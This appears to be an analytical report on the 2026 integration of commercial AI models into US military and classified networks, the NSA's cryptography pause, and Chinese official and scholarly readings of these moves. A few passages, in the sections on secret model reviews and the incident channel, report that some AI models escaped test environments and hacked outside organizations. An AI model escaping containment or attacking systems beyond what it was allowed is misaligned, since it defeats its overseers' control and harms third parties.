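The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first the platform offered only Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model. It runs at Impact Level 5, so staff may not use it for classified information. The Pentagon promised free training and said that Gemini would draw on Google Search to reduce the risk of invented answers.

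Officials expected Claude, ChatGPT and Grok to follow soon, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on August 31. In June, an OpenAI official still expected a launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Adapting one popular product took more than six months, far longer than Hegseth's 30-day target. Later versions may arrive faster, but the delay supports Hickey's view that armed forces adopt civilian AI slowly.

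The Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million GenAI.mil users by May and 1.5 million in June. The total was almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and only slightly higher at the end of August, when MeriTalk reported more than 1.7 million. So over half the workforce had tried the platform, but growth had slowed.

These figures include people who used it once. The Pentagon also reported "tens of millions of prompts" in the first five months. Even 90 million prompts would average about 70 per user, or roughly three a week.

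Much of the work is routine. Officials boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can build small custom tools for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. One official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text. Large companies use chatbots in much the same way, although military logistics may also involve moving ammunition.

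### What Google and xAI agreed to

xAI and OpenAI had already agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" when Google did the same in late April 2026, Fortune reported. Little is public about xAI's terms. More is known about Google's, because an anonymous source described them to the news site The Information. The full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

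The deal amended Google's 2025 prototype agreement, which already covered Gemini on unclassified systems. It extended Gemini to networks the military uses for mission planning and weapons targeting, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

The reported terms allow "any lawful government purpose." According to The Next Web, they also state that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons and the choice of targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control." "Should not" is weaker than "may not," and the reported wording does not specify who decides what oversight is appropriate. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the clause would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as people supervised it, which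 Anthropic had refused to permit.

Google also has no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making," and it must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. The difference matters because a filter can block a request that nobody at the company sees, while a contract term relies on the customer to comply. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized Google's agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," which is a fair description of the surveillance and weapons clause as reported.

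More than 580 Google employees urged Pichai to refuse such a deal the day before the company confirmed it. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google had withdrawn from the drone-swarm contest in which OpenAI and xAI are competing. Google can still decide which military projects its engineers join, but it has little say over what the Pentagon does with Gemini. A foreign analyst could therefore easily misjudge Gemini's military uses by inferring them from Google's withdrawal.

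### The eight-company agreements

On May 1 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use." Oracle joined a few hours after the others. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, the latter a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

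The Pentagon had less in place than the announcement suggested. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, some companies were already under contract but others were still settling the details. The Pentagon gave no prices and did not say when the models would be available. It also did not answer when DefenseScoop asked which companies had full authorization, according to the outlet's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

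Of the eight companies, OpenAI and Google develop closed models, Nvidia and Reflection offer open ones, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide much of the computing infrastructure. SpaceX was presumably included for Grok, since Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and xAI. In 2025 the Pentagon listed xAI's award under AIQ Phase LLC, and by August 2026 it was calling Grok's supplier Starshield AI. A search of Pentagon notices for "xAI" could therefore miss all three names.

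Of the five leading American developers, only Anthropic and Meta are missing from the list. The military may still use their models, since the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos and anyone can download Meta's open models.

### Installing and updating a classified model

A classified network is closed to the public internet, so a developer cannot simply switch on a new version as it does for ordinary customers. The August court ruling on Claude and the reports on Google's contract make the main steps fairly clear:

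1. The developer trains a version of its model and supplies a copy for a cloud environment that the Pentagon has approved for classified data.
2. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the copy before the Pentagon approves it for operations.
3. Military software sends requests to the copy through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. Google's agreement provides this kind of access.
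4. To update the model, the developer supplies a new version, which goes through testing again. The old copy keeps running in the meantime.

The details probably differ between companies. Google, for instance, runs its own classified cloud, so it can be both developer and cloud provider. Anthropic could influence the military's copy of Claude mainly through new versions. Google has promised to adjust filters, which gives the Pentagon a way to change how Gemini behaves without waiting for a new version.

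### Why several suppliers weaken each company's limits

DefenseScoop reported that, until 2026, Claude was the only model from the four 2025 contractors that the Pentagon had built into its classified work. On the day of the May announcement, after the dispute with Anthropic, Pentagon negotiator Emil Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner."

With several companies' models on the same networks, a company that refuses a use mostly hurts itself, because the Pentagon can move the task to a competitor with looser terms. The loosest contract among the capable suppliers therefore largely determines what the military can do. Individual users can switch models too. GenAI.mil now offers "a first, second and third opinion," according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, and an officer whose request one model refuses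 can paste it into another. Open models from Nvidia and Reflection weaken the companies' position further, because a developer can't withdraw a copy that the Pentagon already holds.

There is a good reason to use several suppliers besides bargaining power. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that comparing answers teaches users that the models differ and can be wrong. Kahn also wanted the Pentagon to train staff against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines.

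Even with competition, a company keeps some bargaining power if its model is much better at an important task, as the NSA's reported use of Mythos during the ban suggests. The companies could also insist together on the same limits. But Anthropic's designation showed them the possible consequences of refusing, and OpenAI, xAI and Google had all accepted "any lawful use" terms by the end of April.

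### Secret reviews of unreleased models

The government also influences models before it buys them. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI cybersecurity that set up voluntary reviews of new models. Anthropic's warning in April that Mythos was skilled at finding software flaws had sped up work on the issue. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organizations. The administration invited both companies and Google to discuss the finished framework on August 4, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

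Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of dangerous hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But members of Congress criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc," according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

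The reviews may be less voluntary than the order implies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it as proactive. He does not name the models or give the reasons, so it is hard to judge whether the government was right to stop them. A foreign government would also notice that the agency checking these models for danger intercepts its communications.

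### The NSA's request on cryptography

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the government. VandeHei reported that they had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

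The NSA asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. Unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Anthropic's research has been on hold since October, that Google's practically stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when," and were adding safeguards to keep both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer federal standards designed to withstand quantum computers. But they cited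 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests some discomfort with the request.

The White House promoted the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

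The NSA is considering further rules, Geo News reported. These might require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said deciding "who sees what when" was properly the government's job. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, answered that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research anyway.

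A short pause while banks and websites upgrade their encryption is easier to defend than a lasting one. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and one source said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. It has also kept leading American companies from looking for further weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

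The NSA protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. Seeing new weaknesses first would help with both jobs, and other governments could not tell which one the agency was using them for. Anthropic's pause is especially significant because the Pentagon still officially treats the company as a supply-chain risk. A rival that judged government influence by contracts would have missed it.

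### What still separates classified copies from the public service

The main barrier on GenAI.mil protects users' data, and the products are similar to the public versions. The Pentagon advertises ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience," and Gemini for Government launched with a link to Google's public search engine.

Classified networks are a stronger barrier because they keep the model, its users and their requests on closed systems. This stops secrets from leaking out but still lets in approved new versions of the model, so civilian progress can reach the military without civilian users or foreign analysts seeing the results. Someone testing the public Gemini could learn a good deal about the military copy's capabilities, but not what it refuses to do, because Google may have changed its filters at the Pentagon's request.

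The cryptography safeguards could create a clearer difference between public models and any available to the NSA. Outsiders can test whether public models refuse to look for weaknesses in encryption, but not whether the NSA has access to a model without those safeguards.

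## How Chinese officials and analysts read the moves

Chinese ministries, newspapers, scholars and internet users have commented on American AI companies' military work. Outsiders cannot read the assessments that reach China's leaders, so these public comments are the main evidence of how Beijing understands that work. Some are much better evidence than others. By 2025 Chinese writers were describing Silicon Valley and the Pentagon as partners. In March 2026, during the war in Iran and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, two ministries criticized how the US government was using the companies.

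### Before the 2026 dispute

In October 2025, the state-run newspaper China Daily published *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'* by Shi Bowei, who teaches at a Communist Party school in Zhejiang province. Shi (2025) updates President Eisenhower's 1961 phrase to include two kinds of newcomers. Large technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell the Pentagon cloud services and AI, while startups such as Anduril build products for the military from the outset. Shi considers the shift a return to Silicon Valley's roots, since federal agencies shaped the internet and GPS, and warns that a "Silicon Valley-Pentagon axis" could intensify arms races and lower the threshold for war.

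Much of Shi's evidence is easy to see from abroad, including contracts, the Pentagon's flexible prototype agreements, and the Army's commissioning of four technology executives, which Shi calls "a symbolic merger." Shi does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic, although both had signed Pentagon agreements that summer. China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own, so the article shows what a Party lecturer could argue in a state newspaper but does not establish government policy.

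The business outlet TMTPost covered OpenAI's agreement in *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot*, which concluded that AI had moved from "a purely commercial track to a core element of national security." The article gave the contract's size as $200 million, but the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million at signing. A foreign reader who took the headline figure literally would have overestimated the work under way.

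Official comment from this period is harder to interpret. China's defense ministry did not reply when Reuters asked in November 2024 about ChatBIT, the military chatbot built on Meta's Llama, Pomfret and Pang reported. The question was about China's own use of an American model, so the ministry's silence is weak evidence of how it viewed American companies.

Shi thought that commercial speed and market power had strengthened technology companies' bargaining position with the Pentagon. By the spring of 2026, after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, Chinese commentators were instead writing mostly about the government's power to overrule the companies.

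### The ministries' statements of March 2026

In early March a reporter from Shenzhen TV asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon and leading AI companies were discussing automated tools to probe China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws the United States could exploit in a conflict. Mao Ning, the spokesperson, said the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure, and "pre-positioning" against it, since before AI. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime to disrupt it later.

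Mao said Washington even asked large technology companies to "directly serve" its geopolitical, political and military goals, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). She added that China had raised its concern through several channels and would protect its networks with "all measures necessary."

Mao directed the accusation at the US government, which asks for the help, and did not name or threaten any company. Iran, by contrast, named 18 companies later that month and promised to attack their facilities. But if China believes American developers are helping to map its power grid, it has reason to treat their products and staff as a security risk.

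On March 11, a reporter asked China's defense ministry about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI and about the US military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran. Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesperson, warned that "unrestricted application of AI by the military" and letting algorithms decide who lives would weaken ethical restraints and accountability in war. Jiang said it could also lead to a loss of control like the one in *The Terminator*. Jiang added that China opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance" and wanted the United Nations at the center of AI governance.

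The defense ministry published this answer in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ. The English text of its bilingual transcript, *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control." The Chinese text says only that people should remain in charge of military applications of AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, put the stronger commitment in the first sentence of its English report, *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). A translator may have been explaining the Chinese phrase, but foreign readers received a more definite promise about weapons than Chinese readers did.

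Ministry statements are the best evidence of the position China wants other governments to hear, but weaker evidence of what its leaders believe, because both ministries would have had reason to criticize Washington that month whatever they privately thought. The professional writing of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is a useful check, since much of it is meant to help officers fight. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's China center, found an increase in PLA commentary on American wartime AI. PLA writers presented AI as central to future operations and wanted commanders to observe, decide and act faster than an opponent.

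Morris and colleagues call the defense ministry's criticism hypocritical. It is selective, but the same PLA articles insist on human control and warn against relying too much on automated advice. They describe a "Tacitus Trap," in which repeated errors destroy trust in a system and weaken the commander's authority. So the ministry's concern about losing control has some basis in the military's own debate. The articles also suggest that the PLA sees American practice as something to match, as one would expect in a security dilemma.

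### Commentary on the Anthropic dispute

Two surveys translate a range of Chinese reactions to Anthropic's break with the Pentagon: *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, and *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Both quote selectively, so they show which arguments circulated but not how many people accepted them.

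TMTPost argued that in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence "there has never been a so-called 'neutral zone,'" and that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics will lose to power. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers think their country settled years ago whether AI companies can limit military use, because its companies never claimed that right. In their view, the United States is reaching the same conclusion late and in public.

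The dispute does not fully support TMTPost's claim about neutrality. Anthropic was already a military supplier when the dispute began, so its experience does not show that a company with no defense contracts would have been drawn in. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which he did not carry out, is better evidence for the claim.

Other commentators tried to explain why companies' limits give way. They said AI developers told Washington that their technology was vital to national security because this won them contracts and favorable policies. Amodei, for instance, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The commentators argued that the more officials believed such arguments, the stronger the government's claim to control the technology became. They thought a company could still decide whether to take defense work, but could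 not tell an army how to use what it bought. Thayer drew nearly the same distinction in defending the Pentagon.

Some of these writers concluded that companies always end up yielding to the state. They cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training when a model reached certain danger thresholds. This is weak evidence, because competition with other developers could explain the change just as well, and Anthropic kept its two limits and accepted the loss of its Pentagon business. But the writers were right that one company's refusal would not keep frontier AI out of the military.

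Third, Chinese commentators asked why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can demand access to it. US officials have long made a similar argument about Chinese companies, warning that they are untrustworthy because laws such as the National Intelligence Law can compel them to help the authorities. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests.

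The comparison is somewhat persuasive after Hegseth's threats, but it leaves out that Anthropic could fight the government in court and partly win. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies must hand over user data when their government asks for it.

Chinese officials have made the same kind of argument about distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of "double standards" and "AI hegemonism" for threatening to sanction Chinese companies over the practice. In September the foreign ministry dismissed an American intelligence advisory on distillation, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The hypocrisy charge deserves more weight than the neutral-zone claim because ministries have made it as well as columnists.

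The Atlantic Council points out that the Chinese authorities benefit from presenting the American system to their own public as chaotic and dangerous. State-linked media are good evidence of that message, though their writers may also believe it. Social media reactions are the weakest guide to the leadership's views. ChinaTalk found that users there were mostly amused that the American AI company most hostile to China had received a label previously used for companies like Huawei.

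### The case that Anthropic set limits in both directions

Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the Chinese news site Guancha, disagreed with most of this commentary. In ChinaTalk's translation, it said that Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions," accusing Chinese laboratories of copying its models and refusing the American military full access. The column attributed both positions to Amodei's belief that very capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands.

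If this is right, and the refusal is good evidence that it is, a foreign government should not assume that every American developer simply does what Washington wants. But a Chinese official would find little protection in the limits, since the one on surveillance covered only Americans.

Chinese views on autonomous weapons, Anthropic's other limit, were also less settled than the talk of a lost neutral zone suggests. In February 2025 the scholar Zhu Qichao wrote in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, about who is responsible when a military AI system makes a mistake. Zhu observed that people were moving from operating such systems to supervising them from outside, and treated how to keep the systems within human values as an open question. ChinaTalk takes the fact that such a senior newspaper ran the article as a sign that Beijing was still studying the issue.

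### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Chinese observers already had a reason to see Anthropic as part of the American side, because in September 2025 it restricted Chinese-controlled companies' access to its models. According to the Atlantic Council, its stated purpose was to keep Chinese entities from developing capabilities that might threaten US national security.

Anthropic's ban depends on who controls the customer, so a Chinese-owned retailer that wants Claude for customer service loses access just as a weapons laboratory does. One possible justification is that Anthropic cannot reliably tell which Chinese customers might pass what they learn to the military. Chinese officials could apply the same reasoning to American companies and conclude that their civilian and military work cannot be separated.

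The ban also counts against Xinzhi Observatory's view that Anthropic fears dangerous capabilities more than any particular country, since a rule based only on capability would not need a criterion for Chinese ownership. Meta's exceptions for Llama similarly followed American alliances. Still, a policy that serves Washington's goals does not prove that Washington controls the company, and Anthropic defied the Pentagon five months after the ban.

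Chinese writers noticed how closely Anthropic could monitor its ordinary users. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on an industrial scale and said it had traced suspicious requests to individual researchers. It could not monitor the Pentagon's requests this way. Guanxin, another Guancha column, called the tracing the best possible advertisement for open models, which users can run without the developer watching.

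The business site 36Kr suspected that Anthropic had timed the accusation to help its position in the contract talks, because the accusation came out in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum. ChinaTalk reports no evidence for a link beyond the timing.

### The Fudan University analysis

Chinese scholars have written in more detail than the ministries or the news columns. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote about the dispute in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026). According to the university, Jiang doubted that even powerful models would be reliable in real battles and warned that the Pentagon's push could feed a global arms race.

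Fudan University's *Drawing the Line*, published in June 2026, is the most thorough of these Chinese accounts. Its author, Zhang Aoran, starts with the Pentagon's agreement with eight companies in May. Earlier military AI projects, such as image recognition or drone control, were mostly separate. Zhang argues that the Pentagon is now connecting commercial models, cloud systems and operational data on classified networks, which gives it a permanent capability that it can keep upgrading.

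Zhang identifies three limits on what the military may do with a model. The law allows the most, the company's own policy usually allows the least, and the contract falls between them. When they conflict, a clause such as "any lawful government purpose" lets the government decide. Using several suppliers further weakens each company's policy. But Zhang also argues that a supplier that could block a mission would be making security decisions without a democratic mandate. Zhang therefore proposes graded public rules that neither the companies nor the military could change on their own.

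Such rules do not yet exist in much detail. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," and Zhang notes that "appropriate" can mean almost anything. At a Senate hearing in May, Emil Michael agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating." The administration had asked Congress to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion.

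Zhang calls the difficulty of outside oversight a "visibility gap." A conventional weapon has a physical form, a purchase contract and a testing record. A language model may enter a military system through a software connection and influence which targets officers see first, although nobody bought it as a weapon. Secrecy rules then keep researchers, journalists and even some members of Congress from learning how the system works. Each of the three official checks has its own weakness:

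- Congress often learns about problems late and lacks some classified data.
- Courts deal mainly with companies' rights and contracts, and much less with what happens in operations.
- Purchasing officials are under pressure to deploy AI quickly.

Zhang uses the strike on the school in Minab as an example but does not blame AI for it, because there was not enough public evidence. An investigator would need to know how old the target data was, whether a model had affected the ranking, and how long people had to check it. Zhang therefore wants the military to keep records of the model version and its safety settings, the data and its date, the system's output and confidence, the human review, and the commander's authorization.

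These records would help American investigators and perhaps the families of victims, but they would help the Chinese government only if Washington disclosed them, and they contain operational detail that an army keeps secret. Zhang notes the wider problem that other states have "few mechanisms to verify the specific applications" of a commercial model that a contractor has installed on a classified network. Vaynman and Volpe reached a similar conclusion about AI in general.

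Zhang relies mostly on Pentagon press releases, Western news reports and American research, and accepts that both countries face the same risks of error and unintended escalation. The analysis shows that a careful foreign reader can learn from public sources which companies are involved, the levels of classification and some contract language, but not the individual uses. It is better evidence of informed opinion in China than of government policy. Chinese intelligence agencies presumably know more than Zhang and may trust the United States less.

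### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI at the highest level twice in the fall of 2026. At the White House on September 24, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two sides agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the US preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence," according to a Xinhua report of September 26.

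The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) reported that before the second meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the United States and China would build a channel for reporting risks and compare their methods for testing models. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions."

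The official Chinese account is much less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." The article does not mention military AI or an agreement about it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. China's defense ministry had called for human control of military AI in March, so the Chinese government could easily accept Bessent's version. But only the U.S. side has described an agreement, which is a weak basis for holding China to it.

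Bessent's wording also leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. "Any military decisions" would cover the choice of a single target, while "major military actions" might cover only the start of a campaign. He used the narrower version again in the same interview, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nobody has explained how the arrangement would work.

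Even the stricter version would have changed little in Iran, where people were already involved in targeting and officers approved the strike on the Minab school. The understanding as Bessent describes it would not stop either army from using commercial models, require it to disclose which ones, or keep its work out of commercial data centers. Competition over the technology also continues. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the meeting. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions only days earlier.

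The incident channel agreed in September may be more useful. American models have already escaped from tests. If one hacked a Chinese power company, American officials could use the channel to explain that a private developer had made a mistake. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe that explanation, knowing that their own foreign ministry had accused Washington of asking such companies to serve military purposes.

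## Whether the moves removed a line that rivals could use

Chinese officials would find it easier to believe that a private developer had made an honest mistake if they could still regard some American AI companies as purely private. One argument holds that they no longer can, because the companies' moves into defense removed the evidence they would need:

1. A rival wants to respond only to military AI and to leave commercial AI alone.
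2. Before 2024, AI companies' policies and customer lists helped a rival tell which was which.
3. The companies then dropped or narrowed their bans and took on military customers, so their policies and customers no longer separate commercial AI from military AI.
4. A rival must therefore treat the whole sector as potentially military.

### Whether rivals want to be selective

A rival often has practical reasons to be selective about its targets. Sanctions on every American software company would hurt its own businesses, and missiles that hit a bank's servers do little to weaken an army. But some responses, such as subsidizing domestic chip factories, don't require a government to know which American data centers the Pentagon uses. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, observes that China has few economic means of pressuring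 the American AI industry and has mostly responded by building up its own.

The wish to be selective also depends on what a rival has to lose. In Kot's account, the United States imposed a total trade embargo on China during the Korean War, which lasted until 1971 and did not distinguish between civilian and military buyers. In the 1980s it wanted a stronger China to counter the Soviet Union, and even sold the Chinese military torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. American officials put much effort into telling civilian and military buyers apart only in the 1990s, when they feared China's army but wanted its trade.

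Rivals may also have motives that have nothing to do with uncertainty about American companies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. If so, China would complain about the Pentagon's AI suppliers whatever they did. Iran's target lists followed nationality more closely than military work, which also suggests a motive other than uncertainty. More generally, Kot concedes that hostility might cause a government both to impose harsh controls and to believe that nothing on the other side is really civilian, in which case the blurred line would not explain the controls. The best test would compare two equally hostile periods, one with a clear line and one with a blurred line, but Kot doubts that such a pair exists.

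A clear line between civilian and military work can still matter when a government's motives are mixed, because its officials may disagree. In the 1990s, American companies wanted to sell computers to China, and some U.S. officials thought the sales would help the United States stay ahead. They could defend the trade because it seemed possible to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Under a 1996 rule, Chinese civilians could buy machines rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a license, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. In 2020, about 98 percent of the $22.6 billion in controlled dual-use exports to China still needed no license. A clear line would give Chinese officials who favor restraint a similar argument, though it wouldn't persuade a leader who had already decided to punish American companies.

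### How much the bans revealed

Fortune (2024) wrote that Google's 2018 pledge on weapons left "plenty of wiggle room." The Pentagon's four cloud suppliers had their contract before any AI developer changed its policy. The armed forces and civilian industry also ran much of the same software. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* reports that more than 96 percent of civilian and military codebases contain open-source software, and that Army smartphones and Navy warships run on systems derived from Linux. A company's ban could not bind the government either, because of the Korean War-era Defense Production Act.

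One way to judge such a ban is by whether it was what CSET calls a costly signal, a statement or action that the sender can't back down from without losing something. A public promise "ties hands" only if breaking it hurts. OpenAI deleted its ban in a routine rewrite and kept its customers, so breaking the promise did it little harm. Google's pledge was a somewhat stronger signal, since its staff had fought for it and would object if Google dropped it. The companies could have sent an even stronger one through what CSET calls installment costs, which are commitments the sender has to keep spending on. Continuing verification is an example, but their bans gave outsiders no way to verify anything.

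So the earlier line was weak, and for the cloud companies it hardly existed. Rivals could rely on it more when judging developers that had no cloud business. An analyst in 2023 who inferred from OpenAI's ban on military use that the armed forces had not built its models into their classified systems would probably have been right, even though some service members were using ChatGPT for paperwork.

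The objection that the government can compel a company is also weaker than it seems, because someone still has to adapt the model, test it and connect it to military software. Getting ChatGPT onto GenAI.mil took more than six months even with OpenAI's help. Since 2024 the companies have hired engineers with security clearances and supplied copies of their models that already run on classified networks. This makes it faster to convert the next model to military use and harder to tell military use from civilian use. The moves therefore had a real effect, even if a rival had learned little from the bans.

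### An invented example

A made-up example helps show how much evidence a rival could have lost. Of 200 data centers, 100 run military work and 100 are purely civilian. A rival that knows only this would think any one of them 50 percent likely to be military.

Suppose the operators of 90 of the civilian sites and 30 of the military ones ban military use. A rival that sees a ban is looking at one of 120 sites, 30 of them military, so its estimate of the chance that the site is military falls to 25 percent. Now suppose the bans disappear and the operators of 90 civilian sites and 95 military ones come to hold defense contracts. A rival that sees a contract is looking at one of 185 sites, 95 of them military, so its estimate is 51 percent, almost exactly where it started.

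| What the rival sees (all figures invented) | Civilian sites | Military sites | Chance that the site is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The operator bans military use | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| The operator holds a defense contract | 90 | 95 | 51% |
| A ban, if most military sites' operators had one too | 90 | 80 | 47% |
| A defense contract, but no separate secure section | 72 | 19 | 21% |

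The 47 percent figure applies if the earlier bans did little to distinguish civilian sites from military ones. When the operators of 80 military sites also have bans, seeing a ban barely changes the rival's estimate, and the rival loses almost nothing when the bans disappear. This is probably closer to the truth for actual data centers. OpenAI's ban applied to its models, but many of those models ran in buildings owned by Microsoft, which had military customers all along.

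The last row adds evidence that was still available under the companies' new policies. Suppose 80 percent of civilian sites but only 20 percent of military ones have no separate secure section, and that the same rates hold among operators with defense contracts. A rival that sees a contract but no secure section can then lower its estimate of the probability that the site is military to 21 percent, which is better than the ban allowed. That result depends on how the military sets up its sites. If half of them had no secure section, the estimate would be 40 percent.

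### Whether a rival must suspect everyone

When a sign becomes uninformative, a rival goes back to its earlier estimate of how likely a site is to be military, and the loss of the sign alone does not raise that estimate. A rival that thought only 5 percent of data centers did military work would still put the chance at about 5 percent after seeing one of the invented defense contracts. The rival can no longer rule out many companies, but that does not mean it should respond to all of them as if they were military.

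The rival's best choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the rival is deciding whether to put an operator under sanctions. Let *p* be the chance that the site is military, *H* the harm from ignoring a military site and *C* the harm from penalizing a civilian one. Sanctions make sense if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, so losing the ban changes the decision by raising *p* from 25 to 51 percent. If ignoring a military site is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and the rival would have imposed sanctions even with the ban in place. If penalizing a civilian site is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent, and the rival would not impose sanctions with or without the ban. In this example, losing the ban changes the decision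 only if ignoring a military site is roughly one to three times as bad as penalizing a civilian one.

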